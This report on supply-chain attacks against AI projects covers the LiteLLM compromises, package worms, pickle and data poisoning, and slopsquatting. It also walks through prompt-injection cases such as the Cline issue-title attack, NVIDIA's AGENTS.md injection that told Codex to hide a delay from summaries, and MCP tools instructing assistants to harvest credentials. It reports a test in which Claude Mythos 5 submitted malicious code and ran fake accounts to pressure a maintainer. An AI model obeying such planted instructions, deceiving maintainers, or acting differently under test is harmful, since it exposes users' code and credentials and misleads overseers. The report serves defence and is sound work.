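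LiteLLM 1.82.8 was more dangerous because it contained a `.pth` file. Python reads these text files from its package folder every time it starts. They normally list other folders to search for packages, but Python also executes some of their lines as code. The malicious code therefore ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even if that program didn't use LiteLLM. Choosing wheels avoids build scripts but doesn't prevent this attack, because a wheel can contain a `.pth` file.

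This complicates cleanup because pip is itself a Python program, so running it to remove the package starts the malware again. A second attack of this type hit LiteLLM in October, and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the maintainers told users to delete the malicious files by hand before running pip.

Datadog examined how the March malware started in each version, and its account is more precise than PyPI's incident report, which describes the malware as running on installation. For 1.82.8 the difference is small, because the malware ran when Python next started, and a machine that has just installed a Python package will probably start Python again soon.

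### What the code steals

Both March releases of LiteLLM contained the same credential stealer. It collected environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets, CI/CD secrets and the SSH keys used to log in to other computers. It encrypted this data on the victim's machine so that only the attackers could read it, then sent it to a server with an address resembling LiteLLM's.

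The malware also installed a background program that regularly checked another server for more code to run. If the machine belonged to a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers that run programs together, the malware tried to take over the rest of the cluster. Removing the package doesn't undo any of this, so Datadog Security Labs recommends replacing every credential the affected program could have reached and rebuilding critical systems.

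### How one theft leads to the next release

If a stolen credential can publish packages, an attacker can use it to poison them, steal credentials from the people who install them, and repeat the process. A worm automates this. CanisterWorm, which spread through npm in March 2026, took npm tokens from infected machines, looked up which packages each token could publish, and republished those packages with the worm inside and a higher version number. It also copied each package's original README so that the package's page looked normal.

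Whether a worm keeps growing depends on how many new publishers it reaches from each one it has compromised. Call the average *R*. One initial victim leads to *R* publishers in the first round, *R*² in the second and *R*ᵏ in round *k*. If *R* is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the expected total, counting the first victim, is:

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

With *R* = 0.8, the worm compromises five publishers on average before it dies out. With *R* = 1.5, it would compromise about 58 publishers in the tenth round alone. Growth eventually slows because the worm runs out of new publishers and people start revoking tokens.

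*R* is roughly the product of three quantities: how many other publishers install a poisoned release before the registry removes it, what share of them have a working publishing credential on the infected machine, and how likely the worm is to use that credential before somebody revokes it. Suppose 200 publishers install the release, 2% have a working credential, and the worm uses half of those credentials in time. Then *R* = 200 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 2, and the number of infections grows. If the registry removed each release early enough to cut the installations to 80, *R* would be 0.8 and the worm would die out.

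The number of infected packages is a poor guide to *R*, because one token can often publish many packages. Datadog Security Labs listed 47 packages in CanisterWorm's first large expansion, but they came from only five publishers' namespaces, and 28 were in a single namespace. Averages also hide the importance of a few popular packages. A worm that has spread little for several rounds could grow quickly once it reaches the maintainer of a library that thousands of other publishers use.

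### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

CanisterWorm was part of a larger campaign by a criminal group called TeamPCP. The group also chose targets by hand, using credentials from one project to reach others:

| Date in March 2026 | Target | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Trivy, a vulnerability scanner | Published a malicious version and altered the GitHub components that run it |
| 20–22 | npm packages | Released CanisterWorm |
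| 23 | Checkmarx, a security company | Altered two GitHub components and two code-editor extensions |
| 24 | LiteLLM | Published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 |
| 27 | Telnyx, a telephony library | Published two versions that downloaded malicious code hidden in an audio file |

Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, had disclosed an earlier break-in on 1 March. It replaced its credentials afterwards, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) quotes Aqua as saying this took a few days, during which an attacker with a token that still worked could have stolen the new credentials.

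On 19 March, the attackers changed 76 of the 77 version tags on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. A tag names one version of the code, but anyone with write access can move it to different code. Projects that specified an older, safe version by its tag therefore received the malicious one.

LiteLLM used Trivy to check its own code for vulnerabilities. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, report in *Security Townhall Updates* that the build pipeline didn't pin Trivy to a particular version, so it ran the compromised one. They also report that every step of the pipeline shared one environment, where LiteLLM stored long-lived credentials for publishing its releases. Trivy didn't need those credentials to scan code, so running it in a separate environment would have kept it from accessing the PyPI token.

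The attackers took the token and uploaded their releases to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. The first went up at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and the second soon afterwards.

### Discovery and quarantine

Callum McMahon, a researcher at the company FutureSearch, was the first to report the problem, after a computer with the new version installed ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers had made a mistake. Their code started a new Python process, which read the `.pth` file and started another, until the memory was full. Without this mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for longer.

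PyPI received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the project 1 hour 12 minutes later. The quarantine prevented new installations but couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded. PyPI puts the total exposure at 2 hours 32 minutes.

LiteLLM's maintainers estimate that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and many later accounts repeat that figure. PyPI's longer estimate is easier to believe, because 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions in 40 minutes would be almost 3,000 a minute. All versions of LiteLLM together normally get only about 1,700 a minute.

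The download count also shows how many users accepted whichever version was newest. At the normal rate, LiteLLM would have had about 258,000 downloads in 2 hours 32 minutes. The malicious versions made up about 46% of that, which is consistent with PyPI's estimate that 40 to 50% of installations were unpinned. There were fewer victims than downloads, because an automated build may fetch the same package many times a day.

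Some victims had never chosen to use LiteLLM. The project's *Security Update* (2026) on the March incident warns that an agent framework or MCP server could have installed the package as a transitive dependency. People who ran LiteLLM's gateway from its official Docker image, a ready-made copy that includes its dependencies, were safe because the image used pinned versions.

The hypothetical log-summarising library calls its models through a gateway. If that gateway were LiteLLM and the library didn't pin its version, any job that installed dependencies that morning could have downloaded a malicious version. A compromise of the release job or the maintainer's laptop would have done the most damage.

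### How many organisations lost credentials

In August 2026, the security company Hudson Rock (2026) analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of the stolen data containing 433,909 files, and traced 118,829 sets of data from CI runners to 2,488 corporate domains. Another security company, CloudSEK, analysed a separate collection of about 434,000 files and put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026).

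An exposed organisation hasn't necessarily suffered a break-in. CloudSEK's "high confidence" label refers to whose systems a file came from, not whether anyone used the credentials in it (The Hacker News, 2026). Corgea (2026) adds that the counts don't prove LiteLLM alone exposed every organisation named. TeamPCP had been collecting credentials through Trivy for five days before it reached LiteLLM.

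Other victims are probably missing from the counts. GitGuardian (2026) notes that many of the files contain no email address, domain or machine name, so nobody can identify their owners and warn them. Identifying details can also be misleading. Hudson Rock found one set of data with an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that it came from a subsidiary.

### A second compromise with valid signatures

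LiteLLM tightened its release process after March. It adopted trusted publishing, began signing its Docker images, and limited publishing to one account tied to a laptop in the office. LiteLLM acknowledged that on 21 October 2026 its own pipeline still built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's investigation. In May, somebody put a file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM system in a public repository. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. On 10 October, the attacker used it to enter the system and take a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The token gave the attacker control of all LiteLLM's repositories, and malicious workflows then collected similar tokens from two engineers.

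LiteLLM had also relaxed its publishing rule that week to speed up releases, so that any two engineers could start and approve one. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it.

LiteLLM's pipeline took its source code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The resulting packages had valid signatures because the pipeline had built them. This type of signature identifies the builder, so it offers little protection when an attacker controls the build.

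The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour 40 minutes. The security company Wiz estimated that it received about 49,000 downloads. Ankura (2026) reports that nobody has established a link to the March attackers.

### ChainDrop, Tensorlake and agent-framework

ChainDrop, a worm based on Shai-Hulud, also produced packages with valid attestations. On 4 August 2026, attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a data-storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads on npm. They added malicious files to the main branch and immediately created a release, which GitHub's automation built and signed as usual. The malicious code was visible in the public repository, unlike in LiteLLM's March releases, but reviewers had no time to look at it before publication.

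The worm used stolen npm and GitHub tokens to spread further and reached packages associated with companies such as Deliveroo and Qlik. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports more than 430 affected packages, while other outlets have counted as many as 1,300.

Detection can be much faster than it was for LiteLLM. In October 2026, detecting a poisoned release of the Tensorlake SDK, a library for building AI applications, took about 11 minutes. But even 11 minutes would allow about 8,600 downloads of a very popular package, at the rate people downloaded LiteLLM's malicious versions in March.

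Removing a poisoned release may not stop the attacker either, because quarantining it doesn't cancel the access used to publish it. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of agent-framework, Microsoft's official toolkit for building agents, then uploaded another after PyPI quarantined the first. Both appeared within 33 minutes, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*. None of the early reports explained how the attacker got access.

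Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that both malicious versions used a `.pth` file, as LiteLLM 1.82.8 did, so the malware ran every time Python started. The toolkit continued to work normally. In the second version, the attacker gave the file a name that suggested a diagnostic tool and restored another file to Microsoft's original, which made the changes harder to spot.

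The malware looked for stored credentials and also requested new, short-lived tokens from cloud services. Replacing stored keys afterwards doesn't cancel any tokens the attacker obtained this way. The security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service had issued a token.

### Model files that run code

AI projects also download trained models, often from Hugging Face, and some model files can run code. A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers it learned during training. PyTorch traditionally saves these with pickle, Python's general-purpose format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and these instructions can call functions. An attacker can add a call that runs a command on the user's computer when Python loads the file. The model may still work normally, giving the user no reason to suspect an attack.

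Safetensors, a format developed at Hugging Face, contains no such instructions. The file begins with the name, shape and type of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The program that loads it only has to copy the numbers into memory.

PyTorch kept pickle but restricted it. Since version 2.6, released in 2025, its standard loading function has by default accepted only a limited set of instructions. This works only if the restriction has no gaps, and researchers found one in earlier versions that let a malicious file run code even with the restriction switched on.

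Storing a model's weights in a safer format, such as Safetensors, protects only that file. Some models also come with their own Python code, which a user has to run to use the model, and that code can do anything an ordinary package can.

Poisoned training data differs from a malicious pickle file, which compromises the computer that opens it even if the model inside is sound. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves. It might, for instance, write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. Because the fault is in the weights, a Safetensors file can contain it, and a scanner that looks for executable code won't find it.

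### Whether attackers come for the model keys

The October attack on LiteLLM was at least partly an attempt to steal the keys a gateway uses to call model vendors. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* quotes LiteLLM's finding that the attacker was after these "upstream inference API tokens". The malware tried to copy them from the gateway's database. About four and a half hours after the theft, the attacker was testing whether stolen Amazon credentials gave access to AI models.

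Stolen model keys are worth money because criminals can resell access to the models. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that, by Wiz's count, at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications disclosed security incidents between October and early November 2026. In several cases, attackers used customers' model keys at the customers' expense.

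Wiz tracked keys stolen from two companies. Somebody tested each key with a single request about 30 minutes after the theft, and heavy use began days later. One key was used for about 800,000 calls in 30 hours and the other for about 1.7 million in 13 hours, though many of the second key's calls failed. Wiz estimated the usage would cost more than $100,000 at list prices. These keys came from hosting platforms, not poisoned packages, but a thief could use keys stored in a gateway the same way.

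The March campaign was less selective. TeamPCP's malware took cryptocurrency wallets and database passwords as well as model keys, and within nine days the group had also attacked two security companies and a telephony library. Endor Labs researchers quoted by ITPro thought the group picked tools that run where valuable credentials are likely to be. Both model gateways and vulnerability scanners fit that description. ChainDrop started with a storage library with no particular connection to AI.

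The attackers also got in through ordinary weaknesses. LiteLLM was vulnerable in March because it ran an unpinned scanner beside its publishing token, and in October because nobody had revoked a leaked key. ChainDrop began with a hijacked GitHub account. Check Point, a security company, found two other serious flaws in LiteLLM, since fixed, that could have let a gateway's users take it over or steal its keys. Check Point called them "well understood classes of security error", according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*.

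The model keys help explain why a gateway attracts attackers, but not how they get into one. These cases are a handful of prominent incidents, so they don't show that AI packages face more attacks than other packages with as many users and credentials. A project that holds no model keys isn't safe from a worm like ChainDrop, which only needs a credential that can publish the project's packages.

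## Attacks that join AI agents and package registries

An agent that can install packages connects prompt injection to code poisoning. Text written by a stranger can lead the agent to install malicious code, and malicious code on the agent's machine can change the instructions the agent reads. In February 2026, an intruder published an unauthorised release of the coding agent Cline in an attack that probably began with the title of a GitHub issue.

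### From an issue title to Cline's release credentials

Cline's maintainers added a triage agent to their repository on 21 December 2025. According to Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026), Cline's own account of the incident, any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. *PromptPwnd* had described this kind of mistake the same month.

The security researcher Adnan Khan worked out how a stranger could get from there to the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) describes four steps:

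1. The workflow pasted the issue's title into the prompt of the triage agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5. A title that described some package as a necessary tool could lead the agent to install it.
2. The package came from the attacker's own copy of the repository. Its install hook ran the attacker's code on the runner, and the model had no chance to inspect that code first.
3. The attacker's code replaced files in GitHub's cache, where workflows keep downloaded dependencies to save time.
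4. Cline's nightly release job loaded the replaced files and ran them. That job held credentials for npm and for two stores that distribute editor extensions.

The triage job was riskier than its permissions suggested because workflows on a project's main branch share a cache, even if they never use it deliberately. The job's access token could read the repository and edit issues, and its only other credential was an Anthropic API key. Someone who checked only those permissions would have expected wrong labels and a stolen key at worst.

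GitHub doesn't let a workflow overwrite an existing cache entry, but it deletes old entries when the cache exceeds its size limit. An attacker can therefore fill the cache with junk and then save new entries under the deleted entries' names. Until November 2025, GitHub deleted old entries only once a day. It now deletes them immediately, so an attacker can replace an entry in a single run.

The nightly credentials could also publish ordinary releases, because both extension stores tie a credential to the publisher rather than to one extension, and Cline used the same npm package for nightly and ordinary versions.

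### What Khan showed and what the intruder did

Khan tested the first part of this path on a copy of the repository with a personal API key. Claude installed the package in every attempt. Khan hadn't tried the later steps on Cline, but had used the same cache technique in reports to other projects.

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and sent several more messages over the next five weeks, but got no substantive answer. After Khan published the findings on 9 February, the maintainers removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and started replacing their credentials. However, they deleted the wrong npm token, and the exposed one still worked even though the npm page they checked showed no active tokens.

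The next day, Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and extension-store credentials. Khan forwarded the claim to Cline, which replied that it had revoked all the credentials. On 17 February, someone used the npm token that still worked to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

The release differed from the previous one only in its version number and a new install hook, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the compromised release (The Hacker News, 2026). A researcher at Endor Labs, another security company, rated the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the release didn't start its background service. Cline's editor extensions were unaffected.

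Bargury's *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) reconstructs the intruder's actions from an archive of public GitHub activity, with help from an AI tool. On 28 January an account with a name resembling that of GitHub's automation opened an issue on Cline's repository. The issue's title closely followed Khan's test attack, which was then visible in Khan's public test copy. The account closed the issue five minutes later.

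| Step | What Khan demonstrated | Evidence about the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| An issue title makes the agent install a package | Worked in every test on a copy | An issue with such a title on 28 January |
| The package's code replaces files in the cache | Not tested on Cline | Unusual failures in the nightly release job, 31 January to 3 February |
| The release job leaks the npm token | Not tested on Cline | The anonymous claim of 10 February |
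| Somebody publishes a release with the token | Not tested on Cline | Version 2.3.0 on 17 February |

The evidence fits together well but doesn't prove that one person took all four steps. Bargury couldn't recover the script that the intruder's package downloaded, so outsiders can't check what it did. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen. The Hacker News presents Khan's whole path with more certainty than the evidence allows.

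Bargury thinks the intruder was hunting for bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. The release was harmless, and the same account had recently probed a test repository another company had set up for bounty hunters. But an attacker could have used the same token to publish malware.

Cline has removed its triage agent and now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing, which would have made a token stolen in January useless by 17 February. Rizwan concludes that letting a model run shell commands while it reads untrusted text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

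### A library that rewrites an agent's instructions

A prompt injection can also come from a poisoned package. Security testers at the chip company NVIDIA wrote a malicious library in the programming language Go, added it to a small program that prints a greeting, and asked Codex to change the greeting. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes the result.

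When the library ran, it checked for a setting that exists in Codex's environment and behaved normally if the setting was absent. If the setting was present, the library wrote a new AGENTS.md file, which Codex treated as the project's own guidance. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute pause to the program, ignore the user's request, and leave the pause out of every summary.

Codex added the pause and a code comment with instructions for AI summarisers not to mention it. The summary of the resulting pull request left out the pause. The attack therefore used two injections, one in the instruction file and one in the code comment.

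NVIDIA reported the attack to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI concluded in August that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of an already compromised dependency, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment.

OpenAI's argument is strong for this attack. The program calls the malicious library every time it runs, so the library could have paused for five minutes or edited the program's source files without any help from an agent. The pull request still listed the changed lines, so a maintainer who read them would have seen the pause.

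An agent does give the attacker some advantages, though. If the maintainer merges the agent's change, it becomes part of the project's own code and stays there even after someone removes the malicious library. The attacker also doesn't need to know the victim's code, because the agent can adapt a general instruction to any project. When OpenAI asked what the agent added to the attack, NVIDIA pointed to this adaptability and to the limits of checking changes by hand.

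The test was a single demonstration on the mid-2025 version of Codex, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work or whether it would work now. Success probably depends on the model, since gpt-5 followed malicious instruction files in later tests by Isbarov and colleagues, but gpt-5.4 didn't.

Criminals were trying a related method by February 2026. The security company Socket found a worm it called SANDWORM_MODE in 19 npm packages, some with names resembling those of Claude Code and other AI tools. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) reports that the worm added a malicious MCP server to the settings of Claude Code, Cursor and several other assistants. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each with hidden instructions for the assistant to read login keys, cloud credentials and npm tokens and put them in a folder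 for the worm to collect.

The worm's own code searched for many of the same credentials, as Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) explains, so the worm didn't depend on the assistants. The injected instructions gave it a second way to get them, and a coding agent that reads a login key might attract less attention than an unusual program that does.

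### Worms that hide in agents' settings

Several coding tools let a project define commands that run automatically, for example when a developer starts an agent session. These commands resemble install hooks, but they run when someone opens a project rather than installs a package.

The Miasma worm used them in June 2026. One part of the attack put malicious code in 57 npm packages. In another, the worm used stolen GitHub credentials to add malware directly to projects' repositories, along with settings that would start it. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026) found five ways of starting the same malicious file:

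| Tool | What starts the malware | Does a model have to obey an instruction? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A command that runs at the start of a session | No |
| Gemini CLI | A command that runs at the start of a session | No |
| Cursor | A project rule with an instruction to run the file | Yes |
| VS Code, a code editor | A task that runs when the user opens the folder | No |
| npm | An altered command for running the project's tests | No |

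Only the Cursor rule is a prompt injection. The harness, editor or package manager runs the other four commands itself, so the developer would still be exposed to them even if the model followed none of the planted instructions.

According to SafeDep's analysis, an infected repository is safe to clone but not to open in one of these tools. The tool may first ask the user to trust the folder, but sources differ on how much protection this gives. Fogel (2026), in *Your agents answer to Hades*, reports that several of the planted commands run without a prompt and with all the developer's permissions. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), which covers a later worm that uses the same method, reports that the protection depends on the tool and its settings.

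Miasma worked too quickly for a maintainer to intervene. It created a public repository to hold stolen credentials, and about 25 seconds later it started changing one maintainer's projects. It infected five of them within 49 seconds. In a Microsoft project, the attacker used a real contributor's access token and backdated the change to 2020 so it looked like old code.

SafeDep found 123 infected repositories through GitHub's code search and published a list on 5 June. The true number was probably higher, because the search covers only main branches and skips large files. Six days later, 86 of the 123 (70%) still contained live malware, according to SafeDep's *Miasma Worm*. Owners had cleaned 21, and the other 16 were disabled, deleted or private. Almost all the cleaned repositories belonged to organisations or maintainers who had security staff or whose infections had been widely reported,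 so a public warning did little to get small projects cleaned.

Planted settings also make a worm harder to remove. Microsoft found that ChainDrop, the August worm that spread through keyv and hundreds of other npm packages, could add Claude and VS Code settings to many branches of a repository. Opening one of those branches could restart the malware long after it was first installed. Sonar's *Mini Shai-Hulud targets AI coding agents* describes a related worm that searches an infected computer for other projects that use Claude Code or VS Code and adds its commands to those too. One bad dependency can therefore infect projects that never used it.

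Backslash Security notes that npm 12 blocks install hooks by default but doesn't stop commands already in a repository's settings. In the earlier worm model, a developer can now become infected by installing a package or by opening a project, and both add to *R*, the average number of new publishers that each compromised publisher infects. Suppose installations alone give *R* = 0.8, so the worm would die out. If opened projects add 0.3, *R* rises to 1.1 and the worm grows.

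In October 2026, a worm called testmetest showed that planted files can go unnoticed for months. SafeDep first reported it on 21 and 22 October, when it looked like a trial run with no real victims. dasTECHNO reports that the security company JFrog then found infected repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners, with activity going back to July. JFrog also counted 25 npm package names connected with the worm, 15 of which had malicious versions.

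The malicious files were so large that GitHub's code search didn't index them. According to IlSoftware.it (2026), JFrog first found signs of the attack in 26 repositories, but the main files appeared to be empty. JFrog found the malware only when it read the stored files another way. It then checked the same owners' other projects and raised the total to 42 repositories. The number of infected developers is unknown. JFrog also found 27 encrypted files of the attackers' data but couldn't decrypt them.

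Some variants in this family can erase the user's home folder when the stolen GitHub token stops working. Revoking the token immediately, which is normally good advice, could therefore trigger the deletion. IlSoftware.it recommends isolating the computer and disabling the malware before revoking the token.

### Packages that exist only in a model's answer

An attacker can carry out slopsquatting without planting any text, by registering a package name that models invent when they write code and waiting for a developer or an agent to install it.

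Spracklen and colleagues measured how often 16 models released up to mid-2024 referred to packages that did not exist. They generated 576,000 pieces of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages in the commercial models' output did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study on five newer models. In April 2026, each model answered the same set of about 39,969 programming questions, for a total of 199,840 answers. In November, Churilov checked the package names against PyPI and npm. A name counted as missing only if two different checks failed to find it in each of two rounds, at least 12 hours apart. Churilov then used creation dates to identify packages registered after a model had invented their names.

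| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other, partly because it refused or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the questions. About 3.1% of the questions it answered led to an invented package.

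These rates are about the same as those of good commercial models in 2024. DeepSeek V3.2 did much better than the open models of that time, but it is one large model, and Spracklen and colleagues' figure is an average over many models. Its result doesn't show that the smaller open models people run on their own computers have improved. The comparison may also make the newer models look better than they are, because the 2024 questions have been public since January 2025 and could be in their training data.

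The fourth version of Churilov's paper corrects the first three and lowers every model's rate by about a fifth. The most common error was to count some correct code as an invention because it used a Python package that is installed under one name and loaded under another. Pillow, for example, is loaded as PIL.

An invented package name is most useful to an attacker when many models invent it. All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. More than half are one character away from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that models may learn the same wrong names from the same tutorials, or apply a naming pattern where it doesn't hold. If so, one vendor can't fix the problem for the others.

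The 104 names account for 2,699 mentions, an average of about 26 per name, so each name appeared about once in every 7,700 answers. That is rare, but models answer a huge number of programming questions, and registering a package is free. Churilov's software estimated the model fees for the whole study at about $1,160.

The registries block some of the names. Four of the 16 JavaScript names have a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, so outsiders can't register them. Socket judged that the other 12 were available. PyPI reported that 41 names on Churilov's earlier Python list were available.

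### Whether attackers register the invented names

Within about six months, somebody registered 25 (1.1%) of the 2,282 package names that at least one model invented. One of these had a record of malware, and npm removed it. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers out.

An accidental disclosure gave some evidence about whether publishing the names attracts attackers. Churilov meant to share the list of names common to all five models only with PyPI and Socket, but the list was public from 30 April to 7 November 2026. The main test compared these names with similar unpublished names that four of the five models had invented. None of the 87 published names were registered, compared with two of the 101 unpublished names.

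The difference is −2.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to +2.5. Publication had no detectable effect, but the test was small. If 1% of names normally get registered, the test could reliably have detected only an increase to at least about 10.5%. Few people may also have seen the list, as one copy was downloaded only 20 times.

Slopsquatting can also involve previously registered names. At least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries later removed. The models may have learned these names from old code or discussions, but the study doesn't establish their source.

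None of this shows that anyone has installed malware because a model invented a package name. It also doesn't measure what agents do. The models Churilov tested answered without checking a registry, whereas an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can look for the right one. Once an attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds, and an agent with permission to install packages could run the malicious code before a person has seen the name.

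### Malicious code from an agent that nobody hijacked

Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project in July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, says no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cyber safeguards were off, so the test doesn't show how often it would do this in ordinary use.

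The agent itself chose to attack a project outside the test. No poisoned package had changed its settings, and nobody had planted an instruction, so even a prompt-injection filter that removed every injected instruction would not have prevented the attack.

The institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This didn't lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often classified such an attack as harmful when asked separately. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

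Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may come from recognising the test, and that part might not carry over to real work.

For the maintainer of the example log-summarising library, a malicious pull request is equally dangerous whether it comes from a criminal, a hijacked agent or an agent acting on its own. The maintainer can still find the malicious code by reading it carefully. But an agent running several fake accounts could make it look as if many users were waiting for the change, and a maintainer working alone might give in and merge it.

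## Filters and model training against prompt injection

Most defences against prompt injection try to keep the model from following planted instructions. A developer can mark or clean untrusted text before the model reads it, train the model to ignore instructions in data, or add a second program to detect attacks. The researchers who proposed these methods usually reported large reductions in successful attacks, but they mostly tested static attacks, whose text doesn't change in response to the defence. An adaptive attacker keeps changing the text until it works. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to break twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the study that Willison cited.

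### Marking untrusted text

Spotlighting changes untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) described three versions. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so the marking appears throughout. Encoding converts the text into a format such as base64, which looks unintelligible to a person but can be read by a capable model. In each version, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

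Hines and colleagues tested the defences on 1,000 documents containing variations on one simple attack, an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking reduced the attack's success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. Delimiting only halved the rate, and an attacker who learned which symbols the developer used could imitate them. Datamarking may not suit code, and encoding the text made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at ordinary tasks.

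*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in typical attack phrases. If so, spotlighting's marks helped more by garbling the attack than by identifying where the text came from. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, static attacks on a spotlighted agent succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95%.

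### Separate channels for instructions and data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate instructions from data in language models, much as phone companies separated control signals from callers' voices. The phone companies did this because old networks carried both on the same line, so people could get free calls with a toy whistle of the right pitch.

With StruQ, the developer supplies the instruction and the data separately. A program called the front end removes any reserved separators from the data, then uses those separators to join the instruction and the data. The model's training includes examples in which the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

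The front end can reliably keep an outsider from adding a real separator. But the instruction and the data enter the model as one sequence, and only training makes the model treat them differently. In StruQ's original tests on a Llama model, handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. StruQ reduced the success rate of one automated attack from 97% to 9%, but a stronger one succeeded 58% of the time. Nasr and colleagues later succeeded in every case they tried.

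StruQ also requires changing the model itself. A project that rents a commercial model can't do this and has to rely on the vendor's training.

### Training a model to prefer the right answer

StruQ's training only makes the correct answer more likely. A model can produce so many different answers that this may barely reduce the chance of the attacker's answer. SecAlign (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) trains the model on both answers.

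Each training example has three parts. The input *x* might be a request to summarise a crash report that contains a planted request for a poem. The preferred answer *y*₁ is the summary, and the rejected answer *y*₂ is the poem. A program can make these examples by pasting the instruction from one exercise into the data of another.

Training tries to minimise this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(*y*₁|*x*) / π₀(*y*₁|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*₂|*x*) / π₀(*y*₂|*x*) ) ] )

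Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gives it. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the summary has become, and the second does the same for the poem. The function σ converts the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls the scale. Comparing the model with the original discourages changes that would damage its other abilities.

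Before training, both logarithms are zero, so the loss is 0.69. If training makes the summary twice as likely and the poem a thousand times less likely, the loss falls to 0.38.

In the original tests, SecAlign stopped all the simple attacks. The strongest attacks succeeded 1% of the time on a Mistral model and 8% on a Llama 3 model, compared with 27% and 45% for StruQ. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, then achieved success rates of 75% and 57% against SecAlign's Mistral and Llama 3 models. Their attack requires the model's weights, so it is mainly a concern for models that anyone can download.

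*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) puts the planted instruction at random positions and uses the model's own answers as training examples, which helps keep the model useful. Static attacks on the resulting model succeeded 2% of the time in a test with simulated office tasks, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

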